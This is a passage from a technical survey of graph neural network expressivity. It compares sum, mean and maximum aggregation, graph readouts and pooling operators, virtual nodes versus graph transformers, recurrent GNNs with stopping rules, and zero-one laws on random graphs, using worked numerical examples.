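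Hauke and Wałęga could not settle how sum and mean compare in more realistic networks, where the update is a linear map followed by a ReLU and the decision compares the result with a threshold. They conjecture that sums cannot decide whether the fraction of a neighbour's own neighbours that have a feature $P$, averaged over all neighbours of a node, exceeds 1/2. Two mean layers and a threshold can decide this. Approximating the means with sums does not help, because on large graphs the average can be closer to 1/2 than any fixed approximation error.

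Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, compared the aggregations through logic. They worked with directed graphs, where a node's neighbours are the nodes its edges point to. If each graph size may have its own network, each aggregation matches a logic that differs only in what it can express about neighbours:

- maximum matches modal logic, which can express "some neighbour" and "every neighbour";
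- mean matches ratio modal logic, which can express "at least a fraction $r$ of the neighbours";
- sum matches graded modal logic, which can express "at least $k$ neighbours".

On graphs of a given size, each of these logics is strictly stronger than the one before it, which matches the order in Hauke and Wałęga's result.

When a single network must work on graphs of every size, the ranking of sum, mean and maximum by expressive power depends on whether the update functions are continuous, as they are with ReLU or sigmoid units. With continuous updates and a threshold at the end, mean networks can express less than maximum networks. A mean network can express "some neighbour has $P$", which is true when the mean of $P$ is above 0, but not "every neighbour has a neighbour with $P$", which a maximum network can.

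The reason is that a mean does not change if we replace every node by $m$ copies and every edge by edges between all the copies of its endpoints. When $m$ is large, adding one neighbour to a node barely changes any mean, so a continuous network's output barely changes either. Suppose the network answers yes when its output is above a threshold, and the statement is true at some node. If we make enough copies and then give one copy of that node an extra neighbour that has no neighbour with $P$, the statement becomes false there, but the output stays above the threshold.

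The network still fails if it answers yes at the threshold as well as above it. Consider a node whose neighbours all have neighbours, none of them with $P$, so that the output is below the threshold. If we again make many copies and give each of the node's neighbours one extra neighbour with $P$, the statement becomes true but the output stays below the threshold.

Schönherr and Lutz proved that continuous mean networks match exactly the part of modal logic that never mixes "some" and "every" in this way. Their result concerns properties that monadic second-order logic can define, a logic that can speak of sets of nodes. The different settings give these orders, from weakest to strongest:

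| Setting | Order |
|---|---|
| A separate network for each graph size | maximum, mean, sum |
| One network, any update functions | maximum, mean, sum, arbitrary aggregation |
| One network, continuous updates, properties definable in monadic second-order logic | mean, maximum, sum |

A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as its input is positive, restores the first order because it maps even a tiny positive mean to 1. The thermometer code relies on this. Hauke and Wałęga leave open whether ReLU units could replace the step function in their result. On directed graphs, the theorem of Schönherr and Lutz implies that they could not.

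Outside monadic second-order logic, continuous mean networks and ratio modal logic can each express properties that the other cannot. Continuous mean networks can decide whether more neighbours have a feature $P_1$ than a feature $P_2$, by checking whether the mean of $P_1 - P_2$ is positive. Ratio modal logic cannot express this, because it compares each fraction only with fixed numbers. It can express that more than half of a node's neighbours have $P$ at more than half of their own neighbours, which no continuous mean network can decide.

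## Pooling the nodes into one graph-level answer

The final readout combines all node vectors into one, so it is another aggregation, and sum, mean and maximum lose the same kinds of information as they do on a neighbourhood. In the earlier hand calculation, the nodes of a three-node path held the values 5, 7 and 5 after two layers. Two separate copies of the path hold each of these values twice, because no message passes between them.

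| Readout | One path | Two paths |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 | 34 |
| Mean | 17/3 | 34/6 = 17/3 |
| Maximum | 7 | 7 |

If messages travel only along edges, a network with a mean or maximum readout gives the same output for a three-node path as for two separate copies of that path, whatever functions it uses. Colour refinement distinguishes the two graphs immediately because they have different numbers of nodes. This is why Xu and colleagues require an injective readout, such as a sum over suitably encoded vectors.

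Compared with the sum, the mean loses only the size of the graph. Among graphs with the same number of nodes $n$, the mean separates any two that the sum separates, since the sum is $n$ times the mean. Connected graphs of different sizes can have the same mean. For example, every node of a triangle and of a hexagon holds 9 after two layers, so the mean is 9 for both, while the sums are 27 and 54. Trees are an exception because a tree has $n-1$ edges, so its mean degree is $2 - 2/n$, from which a network can compute $n$.

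The maximum keeps only the set of colours that occur. On connected graphs this matters less as layers are added, because the set of colours then determines their proportions. In the path, each end has one middle node as a neighbour and each middle node has two ends as neighbours, so there must be two ends for each middle node. The same edge counting works for any connected graph after enough rounds, and a maximum readout can then separate as much as a mean readout.

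### When size should count

For some targets, the answer should grow with the graph. The total energy of two molecules far apart is the sum of their energies, and a network that adds up one contribution per atom has this property. With a mean readout, it would predict the same energy for two identical molecules as for one. For other targets, such as the fraction of nodes with some feature, copying the graph should not change the answer, so a mean is the natural choice. A maximum suits questions about presence, such as whether a molecule contains a certain group of atoms.

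If the target depends on graph size, a mean readout discards information that no later layer can restore. If the target is a proportion, a sum readout keeps the necessary information, but the final feed-forward network has to divide one sum by another, which a ReLU network can approximate only over a limited range.

This becomes a problem on graphs larger than those in training. If the training graphs consist of one to ten copies of the path, the sum readout ranges from 17 to 170, but forty copies give 680. Beyond the training range, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear, which is right for a total but usually wrong for a proportion or a yes-or-no answer. A mean readout is 17/3 for any number of copies.

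### Combining the readouts of several layers

Instead of reading out only the last layer, Xu and colleagues apply a readout after every layer and place the results side by side:

$$h_G = \Big[\,\mathrm{READOUT}\{\!\{h_v^{(0)}\}\!\},\ \mathrm{READOUT}\{\!\{h_v^{(1)}\}\!\},\ \dots,\ \mathrm{READOUT}\{\!\{h_v^{(K)}\}\!\}\,\Big].$$

Sum pooling gives (3, 7, 17) for one path and (6, 14, 34) for two. Mean pooling gives (1, 7/3, 17/3) for both, so adding layers does not recover the graph's size.

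If every layer is injective, combining the readouts from all layers adds no distinguishing power, because each colour already includes the earlier ones. It is meant to improve generalisation, since deep colours describe large surroundings and may occur in only one training graph, whereas early ones recur in many. With sum readouts, the combined vector can represent the number of nodes of each colour in every round. The classifier that beat all the networks on the NCI1 molecules also takes such counts as input.

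### Attention as a readout

An attention readout computes a positive weight $w$ for each node from its vector and returns the weighted average

$$h_G = \frac{\sum_v w(h_v)\,h_v}{\sum_v w(h_v)}.$$

This lets the network give more weight to the nodes that matter for the task, but like a plain mean, it cannot distinguish one copy of a graph from several. If the ends of the path have weight 1 and the middle has weight 2, one path gives $(5+14+5)/4 = 6$ and two paths give $48/8 = 6$. Dropping the denominator gives 24 and 48, which distinguishes the two graphs but makes the output grow with graph size again.

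Marcoccia (2026), in *Escaping Oversquashing*, proposes a remedy that keeps the output bounded. The paper applies it to attention inside the layers, but the formula is the same for pooling. The formula adds to the average a learned reference vector with its own weight, which does not depend on the graph. If the reference is 0 and has weight 1, one path gives $24/5 = 4.8$ and two paths give $48/9 \approx 5.3$. As the number of copies grows, the result approaches 6.

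In Marcoccia's test, each label occurred up to 12 times among the inputs, and the network had to report both the label and its count. Ordinary attention got every label right but only 28% of the counts. With the reference, it got every label and count right, though in a single training run. Large counts are harder to read from a bounded value. With equal weights and $n$ nodes, the reference's share of the total is $1/(1+n)$, which differs by only about 0.0001 between 100 nodes and 101.

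### Merging nodes in stages

Hierarchical pooling shrinks the graph in steps, with message-passing layers in between, much as image networks reduce the resolution of a picture. Each step replaces the nodes with a smaller number of supernodes. It first assigns a share $s_{ij}$ of each node $i$ to each supernode $j$, then computes vectors for the supernodes, and finally connects them with edges.

Bianchi and Lachi (2023), in *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks*, found three conditions under which such a step preserves the distinguishing power of the layers before it:

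1. Whenever colour refinement separates two graphs, the layers before pooling give them node vectors with different sums.
2. The shares of every node add up to the same positive constant $\lambda$.
3. The vector of supernode $j$ is the weighted sum $\sum_i s_{ij} h_i$.

The proof is one line. Adding up the vectors of all supernodes gives

$$\sum_j \sum_i s_{ij} h_i = \sum_i h_i \sum_j s_{ij} = \lambda \sum_i h_i,$$

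which differs between the two graphs by the first condition, so their supernodes cannot all have the same vectors. If the path's middle node goes half to one supernode and half to another, and each end goes wholly to one of them, both supernodes hold 8.5 and the total is still 17. The edges between supernodes play no part in the argument.

DiffPool, MinCutPool and DMoN meet the conditions because they compute the shares with a softmax, which makes each node's shares add up to 1. k-MIS, which assigns every node to one of a set of centres spread over the graph, also meets them. Graclus merges pairs of neighbours and usually takes the maximum of their two vectors, so Bianchi and Lachi replaced the maximum with a sum. They also count ECPool, which merges the endpoints of high-scoring edges, among the operators that meet the conditions. ECPool does not strictly meet the third condition, because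 it multiplies each merged vector by the score of its edge. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing one does not prove that ECPool loses information.

Four common operators violate the second condition because they discard nodes. Top-k ranks the nodes by a learned score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. SAGPool, from *Self-Attention Graph Pooling* (2019), computes the score with a graph convolution, so the score also reflects the structure around the node. ASAPool ranks small clusters instead of single nodes, and PanPool derives its scores from the paths through the graph. All four also multiply what they keep by its score, which violates the third condition.

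Suppose two graphs have the node values 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, and Top-k keeps two nodes from each. Depending on the sign of the learned weight, it keeps either the two 4s or the two 1s in both graphs. It drops the 2 and the 3 in either case, so the difference between them is lost however the model is trained.

To test the theory, Bianchi and Lachi built EXPWL1, a collection of 3,000 graphs with 76 nodes on average. The graphs come in pairs that colour refinement can separate. Each pair encodes one logical formula that can be satisfied and one that cannot, and the task is to say which is which. A network of three GIN layers with a sum readout solved it almost perfectly. Bianchi and Lachi then inserted a pooling step before the last layer that removed about 90% of the nodes (80% for ECPool, which otherwise ran out of memory). The table gives the average test accuracy over ten splits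 of the data.

| Pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| DiffPool | 97.0% |
| MinCutPool | 98.8% |
| DMoN | 99.0% |
| Graclus | 99.9% |
| ECPool | 100.0% |
| k-MIS | 99.9% |
| ASAPool | 83.5% |
| SAGPool | 79.5% |
| Top-k | 67.9% |
| PanPool | 63.2% |
| Random shares, normalised | 91.7% |
| Random selection of nodes | 62.8% |

The operators that discard nodes did much worse, and two of them barely beat a random selection. Random shares, which satisfy the pooling conditions, lowered accuracy by only about eight points. Bianchi and Lachi attribute this loss to the scrambled edges between the supernodes, which hamper the last layer. Running time varied more than accuracy. An epoch took 0.33 seconds without pooling, about 0.7 seconds with the three softmax methods and 20.7 seconds with ECPool.

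The number of layers before pooling affects the result. Without pooling, a maximum readout reached 98.3% after three GIN layers but only 66.5% after two. After three layers, single nodes hold enough information to classify the graph, so an operator that keeps only a few nodes could pass the test. Bianchi and Lachi therefore put at most two message-passing layers before the pooling step. They also found the same general ranking of operators on ordinary benchmarks, although discarding nodes does less harm when a small part of the graph determines the answer.

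Pooling can even separate graphs that colour refinement cannot, but the network then loses its invariance. With softmax shares, the hexagon and the two triangles remain indistinguishable, because all twelve nodes have the same vector and hence the same shares. Merging pairs of neighbours can tell them apart. Each triangle shrinks to a single edge, while the hexagon shrinks to a triangle if the merged pairs use up all its nodes, or to a ring of four if two opposite nodes are left over. All edges of the hexagon have the same score, so the order in which the program processes them decides which result it produces, and renumbering the nodes can change the network's answer.

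### A global signal in every layer

A network can also pool all its nodes inside each layer and return the result to every node. The usual device is a virtual node, an extra node joined to all the others, which Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, write as

$$h_{\mathrm{vn}}^{(t)} = U'_t\big(h_{\mathrm{vn}}^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}'_t\{\!\{h_v^{(t-1)} : v \in V\}\!\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = U_t\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ m_v^{(t)},\ h_{\mathrm{vn}}^{(t-1)}\big).$$

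Here $m_v^{(t)}$ is the usual aggregate of the neighbours' messages. The virtual node has its own update function, which distinguishes it from an ordinary neighbour. A layer still takes time proportional to $n + m$.

Adding this global signal does not help separate whole graphs, whether connected or not, because the induction that bounds message passing by colour refinement still works. If nodes of the same colour have equal vectors and each colour occurs equally often in both graphs, the global aggregation gives both graphs the same signal, so it cannot give nodes of the same colour different vectors in the next layer.

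The signal changes the information available to single nodes. A node of a triangle and a node of a hexagon have the same colour in every round, but a global sum gives the triangle's node a 3 and the hexagon's node a 6. It also makes a final mean readout sensitive to size, because every node of the single path now holds 3 and every node of the double path holds 6. A global mean has neither effect. Any two nodes are at most two steps apart through the virtual node, which helps information pass between distant nodes.

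These node-level gains depend on whether the graphs are connected. Compare a hexagon with a graph made of a triangle and three isolated nodes. Both have six nodes, and without a global signal no number of layers separates a triangle node from a hexagon node. With a global signal, they can be separated because the isolated nodes change the signal in the second graph. In two connected graphs of the same size, a global signal separates no nodes that enough layers couldn't separate without it. If two nodes have the same colour in every round, the edge-counting argument shows that their graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, so the global signals are the same too.

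### Virtual nodes and graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node attend directly to every other node, which takes time proportional to $n^2$ per layer. GPS, a widely used design, runs this attention alongside message passing. Because each node computes its own attention weights, two nodes can draw on different parts of the graph, whereas a virtual node sends every node the same summary.

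For some kinds of attention the difference disappears. In linear attention, node $i$ computes

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j \big(\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j}{\phi(q_i)\cdot\sum_j \phi(k_j)},$$

where the query $q_i$, the keys $k_j$ and the values $v_j$ are linear functions of the node vectors and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The sums over $j$ of $\phi(k_j)$ and of the products of $\phi(k_j)$ with $v_j$ do not depend on $i$. A virtual node can therefore collect them once and share them. *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer* (2023) uses this to show that networks with a virtual node can approximate such layers with a constant number of layers of constant width.

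Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues (2024), however, proved in *Distinguished in Uniform* that with full softmax attention, neither GPS nor message passing with a virtual node can approximate everything the other can when one network must work for graphs of every size. For example, message passing with a virtual node can compute $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, but GPS cannot approximate it. A virtual node that sums gives every node the value $n$, and a final sum readout turns this into $n^2$. Attention computes weighted averages, so on graphs without edges the node vectors of GPS stay within fixed bounds, and their sum grows at most in proportion to $n$.

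The argument for the other direction uses edgeless graphs with $\ell$ nodes of one type and $r\ell$ of another. A softmax can weight the second type $e^9$ times as heavily as the first, giving fractions with denominator $1 + re^9$. Averages over all nodes produce only powers of $1 + r$ in the denominator. The two kinds of formula can agree for a few values of $r$ but not for all, and the gap grows with $\ell$.

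Training clearly reproduced the first result. Both networks learned $n^2$ from graphs with 10 to 50 nodes. The virtual-node network's predictions were still perfect at 200 nodes, while the error of GPS rose quickly beyond 50. On the other function, both networks' errors grew outside the training range, and the virtual-node network's grew about twice as fast. Training therefore did not find the exact solution that GPS can represent.

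The comparison on real data gave mixed results. Rosenbluth and colleagues tested GatedGCN, a message-passing network that learns a gate for each edge, with and without a virtual node. The task in the first two benchmarks in the table is to predict which object each segment of an image belongs to. In code2 it is to predict the name of a piece of program code, and in the last two it is to predict properties of molecules. Higher scores are better.

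| Benchmark | GatedGCN | With virtual node | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC-SP | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.444 |
| COCO-SP | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.388 |
| code2 | 0.161 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Peptides-func | 0.677 | 0.682 | 0.653 |
| MolPCBA | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.291 |

A virtual node does not always help. On Peptides-func it lowered the score of a plain GCN from 0.686 to 0.673.

Southern and colleagues offer an explanation for when attention is worth the extra computation. They proved that with a virtual node that takes a mean, each receiving node responds equally to all nodes more than two steps away. Attention has an advantage only if the task needs unequal weights that vary from one receiving node to another. They measured this variation in trained GPS networks and found it three to six times larger on graphs made from CIFAR10 images than on two peptide tasks and on handwritten digits. CIFAR10 was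 also the only one of the four data sets on which GPS clearly beat the virtual node, with 72.3% accuracy against 70.3%. Forcing all nodes to use the same weights lowered GPS's accuracy by 0.8 points there and made little difference elsewhere. Four data sets are few, but this intervention is better evidence than the correlation alone.

They then reordered each layer to pass messages between neighbours before averaging the updated vectors, so that a node's influence on the average depends on its surroundings. This raised accuracy on CIFAR10 to 76.1%, above GPS and close to the 76.5% of the best graph transformer in their comparison. The computation per layer still grows only in proportion to $n + m$.

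Many other comparisons use a single large graph, with some nodes for training and the rest for testing. Shirzad and Sutherland (*Global Communication or Graph-Specific Memory?*, 2026) point out that on such benchmarks the global summary is the same every time the trained network runs. They confirmed this by storing the summaries of four trained models and replaying them, which left the predictions unchanged.

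They also trained versions in which the summary was a free parameter that did not depend on the nodes. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the difference from the original model was within the statistical uncertainty. Of the two exceptions, one favored the original model and the other favored the free parameter. High accuracy on one fixed graph is therefore not evidence that a task needs global communication. Benchmarks with many graphs, like those in the table, avoid this problem because the model has to compute a new summary for each graph.

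## One network for graphs of every size

Message-passing networks match colour refinement only if the network can change with the graph. The constructions that achieve this fix the graphs first and then choose the weights, width and number of layers. *Repetition Makes Perfect* (Rosenbluth and Grohe, 2025) compares using a separate network for each graph size to using a lookup table, whereas a single network for all sizes computes an algorithm.

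A network with $T$ layers cannot match colour refinement on graphs that need more than $T$ rounds, and it can fail even on graphs where two rounds are enough.

### How large the matching network must be

*Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test with Graph Neural Networks* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares the size of the networks that simulate colour refinement on graphs with $n$ nodes.

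| Construction | Length of a message | Parameters in one layer's update | Same weights for every graph of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | order $n$ | at least order $2^n$ | yes |
| Morris and colleagues | order $n$ | polynomial in $n$ | no |
| Aamand and colleagues | order $\log n$ bits | polynomial in $\log n$ | yes, but random, with a small chance of error |

The exponential figure comes from Xu and colleagues' use of the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some feed-forward network simulates the recolouring step, but that network may be enormous.

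Aamand and colleagues save space by giving each colour a short string of random bits. A node sends its colour's string, and the receiver adds up the bits in each position. Suppose one node has the neighbours {red, blue} and another has {red, green}. Their sums agree in a given position only if blue and green have the same bit there, which happens with probability 1/2. For any two different multisets of neighbour colours, the probability that the sums agree in a given position is at most 1/2. With 40 positions, the chance that they agree in all of them is at most about one in a trillion. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, there are about 500 million comparisons between nodes over 999 rounds, so the chance that any two different neighbourhoods get the same sums is below 0.05%.

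A ReLU network then turns the sums into a new short label for the next round. Storing a random string for every possible colour would again take a large table, so the network computes each bit of these strings from a short random seed with a pseudorandom generator. The labels cannot be much shorter, because a graph's $n$ nodes may all need different colours, and distinguishing $n$ colours takes at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

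The guarantee holds for any given graph with high probability over the choice of weights, but it does not provide one set of weights that is correct on all graphs of that size. Labels of order $\log n$ bits take only polynomially many values, far fewer than the number of colours found among the nodes of all $n$-node graphs.

### Counting the bits that reach a node

Rosenbluth (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, used the same kind of counting to bound what any single network can distinguish, assuming a fixed number of layers, ReLU units with rational weights, and nodes without features.

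All nodes start with the same vector, so two nodes that receive the same aggregated vector in every layer end with the same output. If each node receives at most $L$ bits in total from the aggregations, the network therefore has at most about $2^L$ different outputs.

Summing adds few bits. If each of $n$ messages is a whole number below $2^k$, the sum is below $n \cdot 2^k$ and fits in about $k + \log_2 n$ bits. A fixed ReLU network lengthens its input by at most a constant factor. The first layer's messages have constant length, so its sums have $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant, and each later layer multiplies the length by a constant and adds another $\log_2 n$. After a fixed number of layers, $L$ is at most $C \log_2 n$, where $C$ depends on the network but not on the graph. The number of outputs is then at most

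$$2^{C \log_2 n} = n^C.$$

For example, suppose each node starts with the value 1 and repeatedly adds its neighbours' values to its own. After $t$ rounds no node's value exceeds $n^t$, so a sum readout is at most $n^{t+1}$. With three rounds on nine nodes, this network can produce at most 6,561 different outputs, but there are 274,668 non-isomorphic graphs of that size.

Two rounds of colour refinement can produce exponentially many colours. Suppose a node $v$ is joined to $m$ middle nodes, and each middle node is joined to between 0 and $m$ of $m$ outer nodes. The first round colours the middle nodes by degree, and the second gives $v$ a colour that records how many middle nodes have each degree. On these graphs of $2m+1$ nodes, $v$ can get $\binom{2m}{m}$ different colours, which is 184,756 for 21 nodes and about $10^{29}$ for 101. The number roughly doubles with each additional node, so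 it eventually exceeds $n^C$ for any $C$. Every fixed network covered by the bound therefore gives the same output at some pair of centres that colour refinement separates in two rounds.

There are many more graphs than that. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes may or may not have an edge, so there are about $2^{n^2/2}$ graphs on $n$ nodes. Rosenbluth calls this number doubly exponential, a term for growth like $2^{2^n}$, but the wrong label does not affect the comparison.

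The exponent $C$ can be large, so the bound may have no effect on small graphs. If the second layer's aggregated vector has 64 entries of $2\log_2 n$ bits each, it can take up to $n^{128}$ values. The example has fewer colours than that until the graph has about 1,300 nodes. The count alone also does not show that a network cannot answer a particular yes-or-no question, which needs only two outputs.

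### Why the mean escapes the bound

Rosenbluth states the bound for sum, mean and maximum. The proof for sums treats the messages like whole numbers, and the paper extends it to means "by similar argumentation". But a sum of fractions can be much longer to write than the fractions themselves. For example, 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 add up to 247/210, whose denominator is the product of the four denominators.

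In a network that uses only sums and maxima, the denominators come from the fixed weights, so all values in a layer share a common denominator and the bound holds. A mean divides by the number of neighbours, which varies from node to node.

A network with three layers can exploit this. Choose two or more different primes and join a node $v$ to one node $u_i$ for each prime $p_i$. Give each $u_i$ another $p_i - 1$ leaf neighbours, so that its degree is $p_i$.

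1. A sum layer computes each node's degree $d$, and its update stores $\min(1, d-1)$. This is 1 for $v$ and every $u_i$, and 0 for the leaves.
2. A mean layer gives $u_i$ the average of a single 1, from $v$, and $p_i - 1$ zeros. The result is $1/p_i$.
3. A sum layer gives $v$ the total $\sum_i 1/p_i$.

Different sets of primes give different totals. Suppose two sets had the same total but a prime $q$ belonged to only one of them. Multiplying both totals by the product of all the other primes in the two sets turns every term into a whole number except the one from $1/q$, so the totals cannot be equal. If a sum readout replaces the third layer, the network separates the whole graphs by the same argument, because the other nodes contribute only whole numbers.

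The 25 primes below 100 add up to 1,060. Any set of them fits into a graph of 1,061 nodes, with isolated nodes making up the rest, so this one small network gives $v$ more than 33 million different values. The primes up to $\sqrt n$ fit into $n$ nodes, and there are roughly $2\sqrt n/\ln n$ of them, so the number of values is at least about $2^{2\sqrt n/\ln n}$, which grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

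The polynomial bound therefore fails for networks that combine sums with means in exact fractions. It holds for any aggregation if the network rounds every value to order $\log n$ bits. Real networks do round their values. The 33 million totals all lie below 1.81, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to the same number.

### Repeating a layer until the answer is ready

The counting bound also depends on the fixed number of layers. A recurrent network repeats the same layer as often as the input requires, so its numbers can keep growing. For example, a value that doubles every round has about $t$ bits after $t$ rounds.

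Rosenbluth and Grohe proved that repetition is enough to reach the full limit of colour refinement with a single network. Their network applies one layer over and over,

$$h_v \leftarrow F\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big),$$

where $F$ is a fixed feed-forward network with ReLU units and rational weights. Each node starts with its feature, the number $n$ of nodes in the graph, the length $k$ of the longest feature and some constants. One entry of its vector holds the answer, and another is a flag that marks the answer as final.

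Let $f$ be a computable function of a graph and one of its nodes. A single network of this kind can compute $f$ exactly on graphs of every size if and only if $f$ takes the same value at any two nodes that have the same colour in every round and lie in graphs of the same size.

Grohe, in *Logic and the Power of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, divides the construction into three phases. In the first, every node computes its colour. A colour written out as a tree can be exponentially large, so the network stores each repeated subtree only once, which keeps the size polynomial.

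A sum does not determine its terms. For example, in a path of three nodes with the values 3, 1 and 2, the middle node needs the multiset {3, 2} but receives only the sum 5. The nodes therefore send their values in turn, starting with the highest.

To find the highest value, every node sends its value together with a 1, so that a receiver can divide the two sums to get the average. A node that receives an average above its own value temporarily drops out and passes on the average instead. In the example, the middle node receives 2.5 and drops out. One round later, the node with the value 2 also receives 2.5 and drops out. After $n^2$ rounds, only the nodes with the highest value are left. These send their value and a 1 while all others send zeros, and each node records how many of its neighbours have that value. The nodes with that value are then excluded, and the search starts again for the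 next highest value. The construction simulates $2n$ rounds of colour refinement, each of which takes about $n^3$ rounds of the network.

In the second phase, each node builds a graph from its colour. The colour determines how many neighbours of each colour a node of any given colour has. In a connected graph, these counts and $n$ determine how many nodes have each colour. An algorithm that goes back to Martin Otto then constructs a graph with these node and neighbour counts in polynomial time. This graph may differ from the input graph. For example, a node in a hexagon might build two triangles. The output is still correct because $f$ has the same value on both graphs.

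In the third phase, each node runs the program for $f$ on the graph it has built. This is possible because a recurrent ReLU network can imitate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of fractions, as Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1992. They used base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero bit and 3 for a one bit. Adding two such fractions can give an invalid code, since $1/4 + 1/4 = 2/4$ contains the digit 2, which encodes nothing. Rosenbluth and Grohe therefore added parts to the network that convert outgoing messages into ordinary binary fractions and convert the incoming sums back. Another part keeps the nodes synchronized when some take longer than others to finish their local calculations.

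The theorem is far from a practical design. The construction adds at most order $n^{10}k^2$ to the running time of the program for $f$, and for 20 nodes $n^{10}$ alone is about 10 trillion. Grohe also points out that the vectors must hold numbers of unbounded length, even when the answer is only yes or no. It is an open question which functions remain computable with numbers of order $\log n$ bits.

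### Whole graphs and random initial values

For a question about a whole connected graph, every node can compute the answer itself, and an averaging readout returns it. This can fail on disconnected graphs. Take a ring of $a$ nodes with feature 0 and a separate ring of $b$ nodes with feature 1, and ask whether $a$ is even. Colour refinement determines the answer, because it counts the nodes of each colour. In the network, however, no message passes between the rings, so when it stops, all nodes of the first ring hold one vector $x$ and all nodes of the second hold another vector $y$. Both may depend on $a+b$ but not on $a$ alone. The readout receives

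$$\frac{a\,x + b\,y}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ increases while $a+b$ stays the same, this point moves along a straight line. As with the parity of $n$, a fixed ReLU network cannot keep alternating between yes and no along that line. Adding a sum over all nodes to every round removes the problem, and the nodes can then also compute $n$ instead of receiving it as input.

Random initial values remove the limit set by colour refinement. Rosenbluth and Grohe give every node a random string of $3\log_2 n$ bits. A given pair of nodes gets the same string with probability $1/n^3$, so all strings differ with probability at least $1 - 1/(2n)$. On a connected graph, the colours then determine the graph up to isomorphism, and the recurrent network can compute any computable function of it. If two strings coincide, the network returns "no answer", so every answer it gives is correct, and repeated runs make failure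 unlikely. With a global sum in every round, Grohe extends the result to disconnected graphs, including the two triangles.

### When to stop

Without a global sum, the network needs $n$ to determine when to stop. Suppose it must determine whether every node reachable from $v$ has exactly two neighbours. The answer is yes on a ring. Nodes without features hold the same values on rings of every size, so they all stop after the same number of rounds $I$. The middle node of a path with $2I$ edges receives the same messages during those $I$ rounds, so it also stops and wrongly answers yes.

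Rosenbluth and Grohe use this argument for the question of whether $v$ lies on a cycle, which colour refinement cannot determine in general. For example, we can join two triangles through a middle node and make two copies of the result. In each triangle, we then take the edge $ab$ that does not touch the connecting node, and its counterpart $a'b'$ in the other copy, and replace them with $ab'$ and $a'b$. The two middle nodes now lie on a cycle, but no node's colour has changed. This problem does not arise for the question about reachable nodes, so their conclusion stands.

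Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues (2025), in *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus*, remove the need for $n$ by stopping all nodes together, in the first round when every node's flag is raised. For the question about the path, a node can lower its flag whenever its value has just changed. While information from the two ends is still spreading, some node has just changed, so the run continues. Bollen and colleagues proved that such networks can compute, in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the graph, every node property definable in graded modal logic extended with recursion. The stopping test depends on the flags of all nodes, so it is not a message-passing operation.

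They also point out that earlier definitions of recurrent networks offered no usable stopping test. In one, a node counts as a "yes" if its answer eventually stops changing, but no finite number of rounds can confirm that it has. In another, a node counts as a "yes" as soon as it reaches an accepting vector, so one can never be sure of a "no".

Networks without any stopping signal can still compute something. Bonet (2026), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*, studied networks that take maxima or minima and run until their vectors converge. If they can converge to only finitely many different vectors and meet some further conditions, they compute exactly the combinations of two kinds of statement:

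- some walk from $v$ leads to a red node;
- every node that a walk from $v$ can reach is red.

These networks cannot decide whether some walk from $v$ leads to a node from which an endless walk can stay on red nodes. To do so, a network would have to determine that its answer about the endless walk is final before using it. Bonet gives sufficient conditions that can be checked from the weights, unlike the earlier stopping rules.

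In *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits*, Barlag, Holzapfel and colleagues make the stopping rule part of the model. The rule is a function of the round number and all the nodes' vectors. They match such networks with circuits that add and multiply real numbers and keep some results for the next round. For example, a circuit with a few memory cells can compute the nth Fibonacci number by stopping when the round number reaches n. No fixed circuit of additions and multiplications can do this without repetition, because the nth Fibonacci number is not a polynomial in n.

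### Large random graphs

Under a zero-one law, the probability that a fixed classifier outputs "yes" on a random graph tends to either 0 or 1 as the graph grows. Logicians proved such a law for first-order sentences around 1970, and in 2023 Sam Adam-Day, Theodor-Mihai Iliant and İsmail İlkan Ceylan proved several for message-passing networks with a fixed number of layers. In their setting, each pair of nodes has an edge with the same fixed probability, independently of the other pairs, and the node features are independent draws from one distribution.

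The reason is easiest to see for a GCN, which approximately averages the features of each node's neighbors when all degrees are similar. Suppose the features are uniform between 0 and 1 and the edge probability is 1/2. In a graph with 100 nodes, each node averages about 50 features, and the average typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04. With 10,000 nodes, the difference is about 0.004. After one layer, all nodes of a large graph therefore have almost the same vector, and the later layers keep them close together. The readout approaches a vector that depends on the network and the distributions of features and edges but not on the particular graph, so the classifier gives almost all large graphs the same answer.

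The theorem for GCN assumes that extreme feature values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, the activation function does not amplify differences without limit, the readout is a mean, and the limiting vector does not lie exactly on the classifier's decision boundary. To see why the last assumption matters, suppose each node is red or blue with equal probability and the network outputs yes if the average of +1 for red and −1 for blue is positive. The average tends to 0, which is on the boundary, so the output is yes about half the time at every graph size.

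Sums over neighbours grow with $n$ rather than converging. The law for sum aggregation therefore requires an activation function that is constant for large positive and large negative inputs, which excludes ReLU. It also requires that the nodes reach the range where the function is constant together.

Adam-Day and colleagues tested GCN, mean and sum networks with one to three layers on random graphs with edge probability 1/2. As the graphs grew, the share of graphs that each network assigned to a given class moved towards 0 or 1, and the trend was already visible on relatively small graphs. The networks had random weights, so the experiment does not show how soon a trained network would reach the limit.

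A network that obeys the law cannot decide whether a graph has an even number of edges, or whether it has more than half of the possible edges. With edge probability 1/2, each property holds for about half of all graphs of any large size, so a network that gives nearly all of them the same answer is wrong on about half. Colour refinement, by contrast, distinguishes almost all of these graphs from one another.

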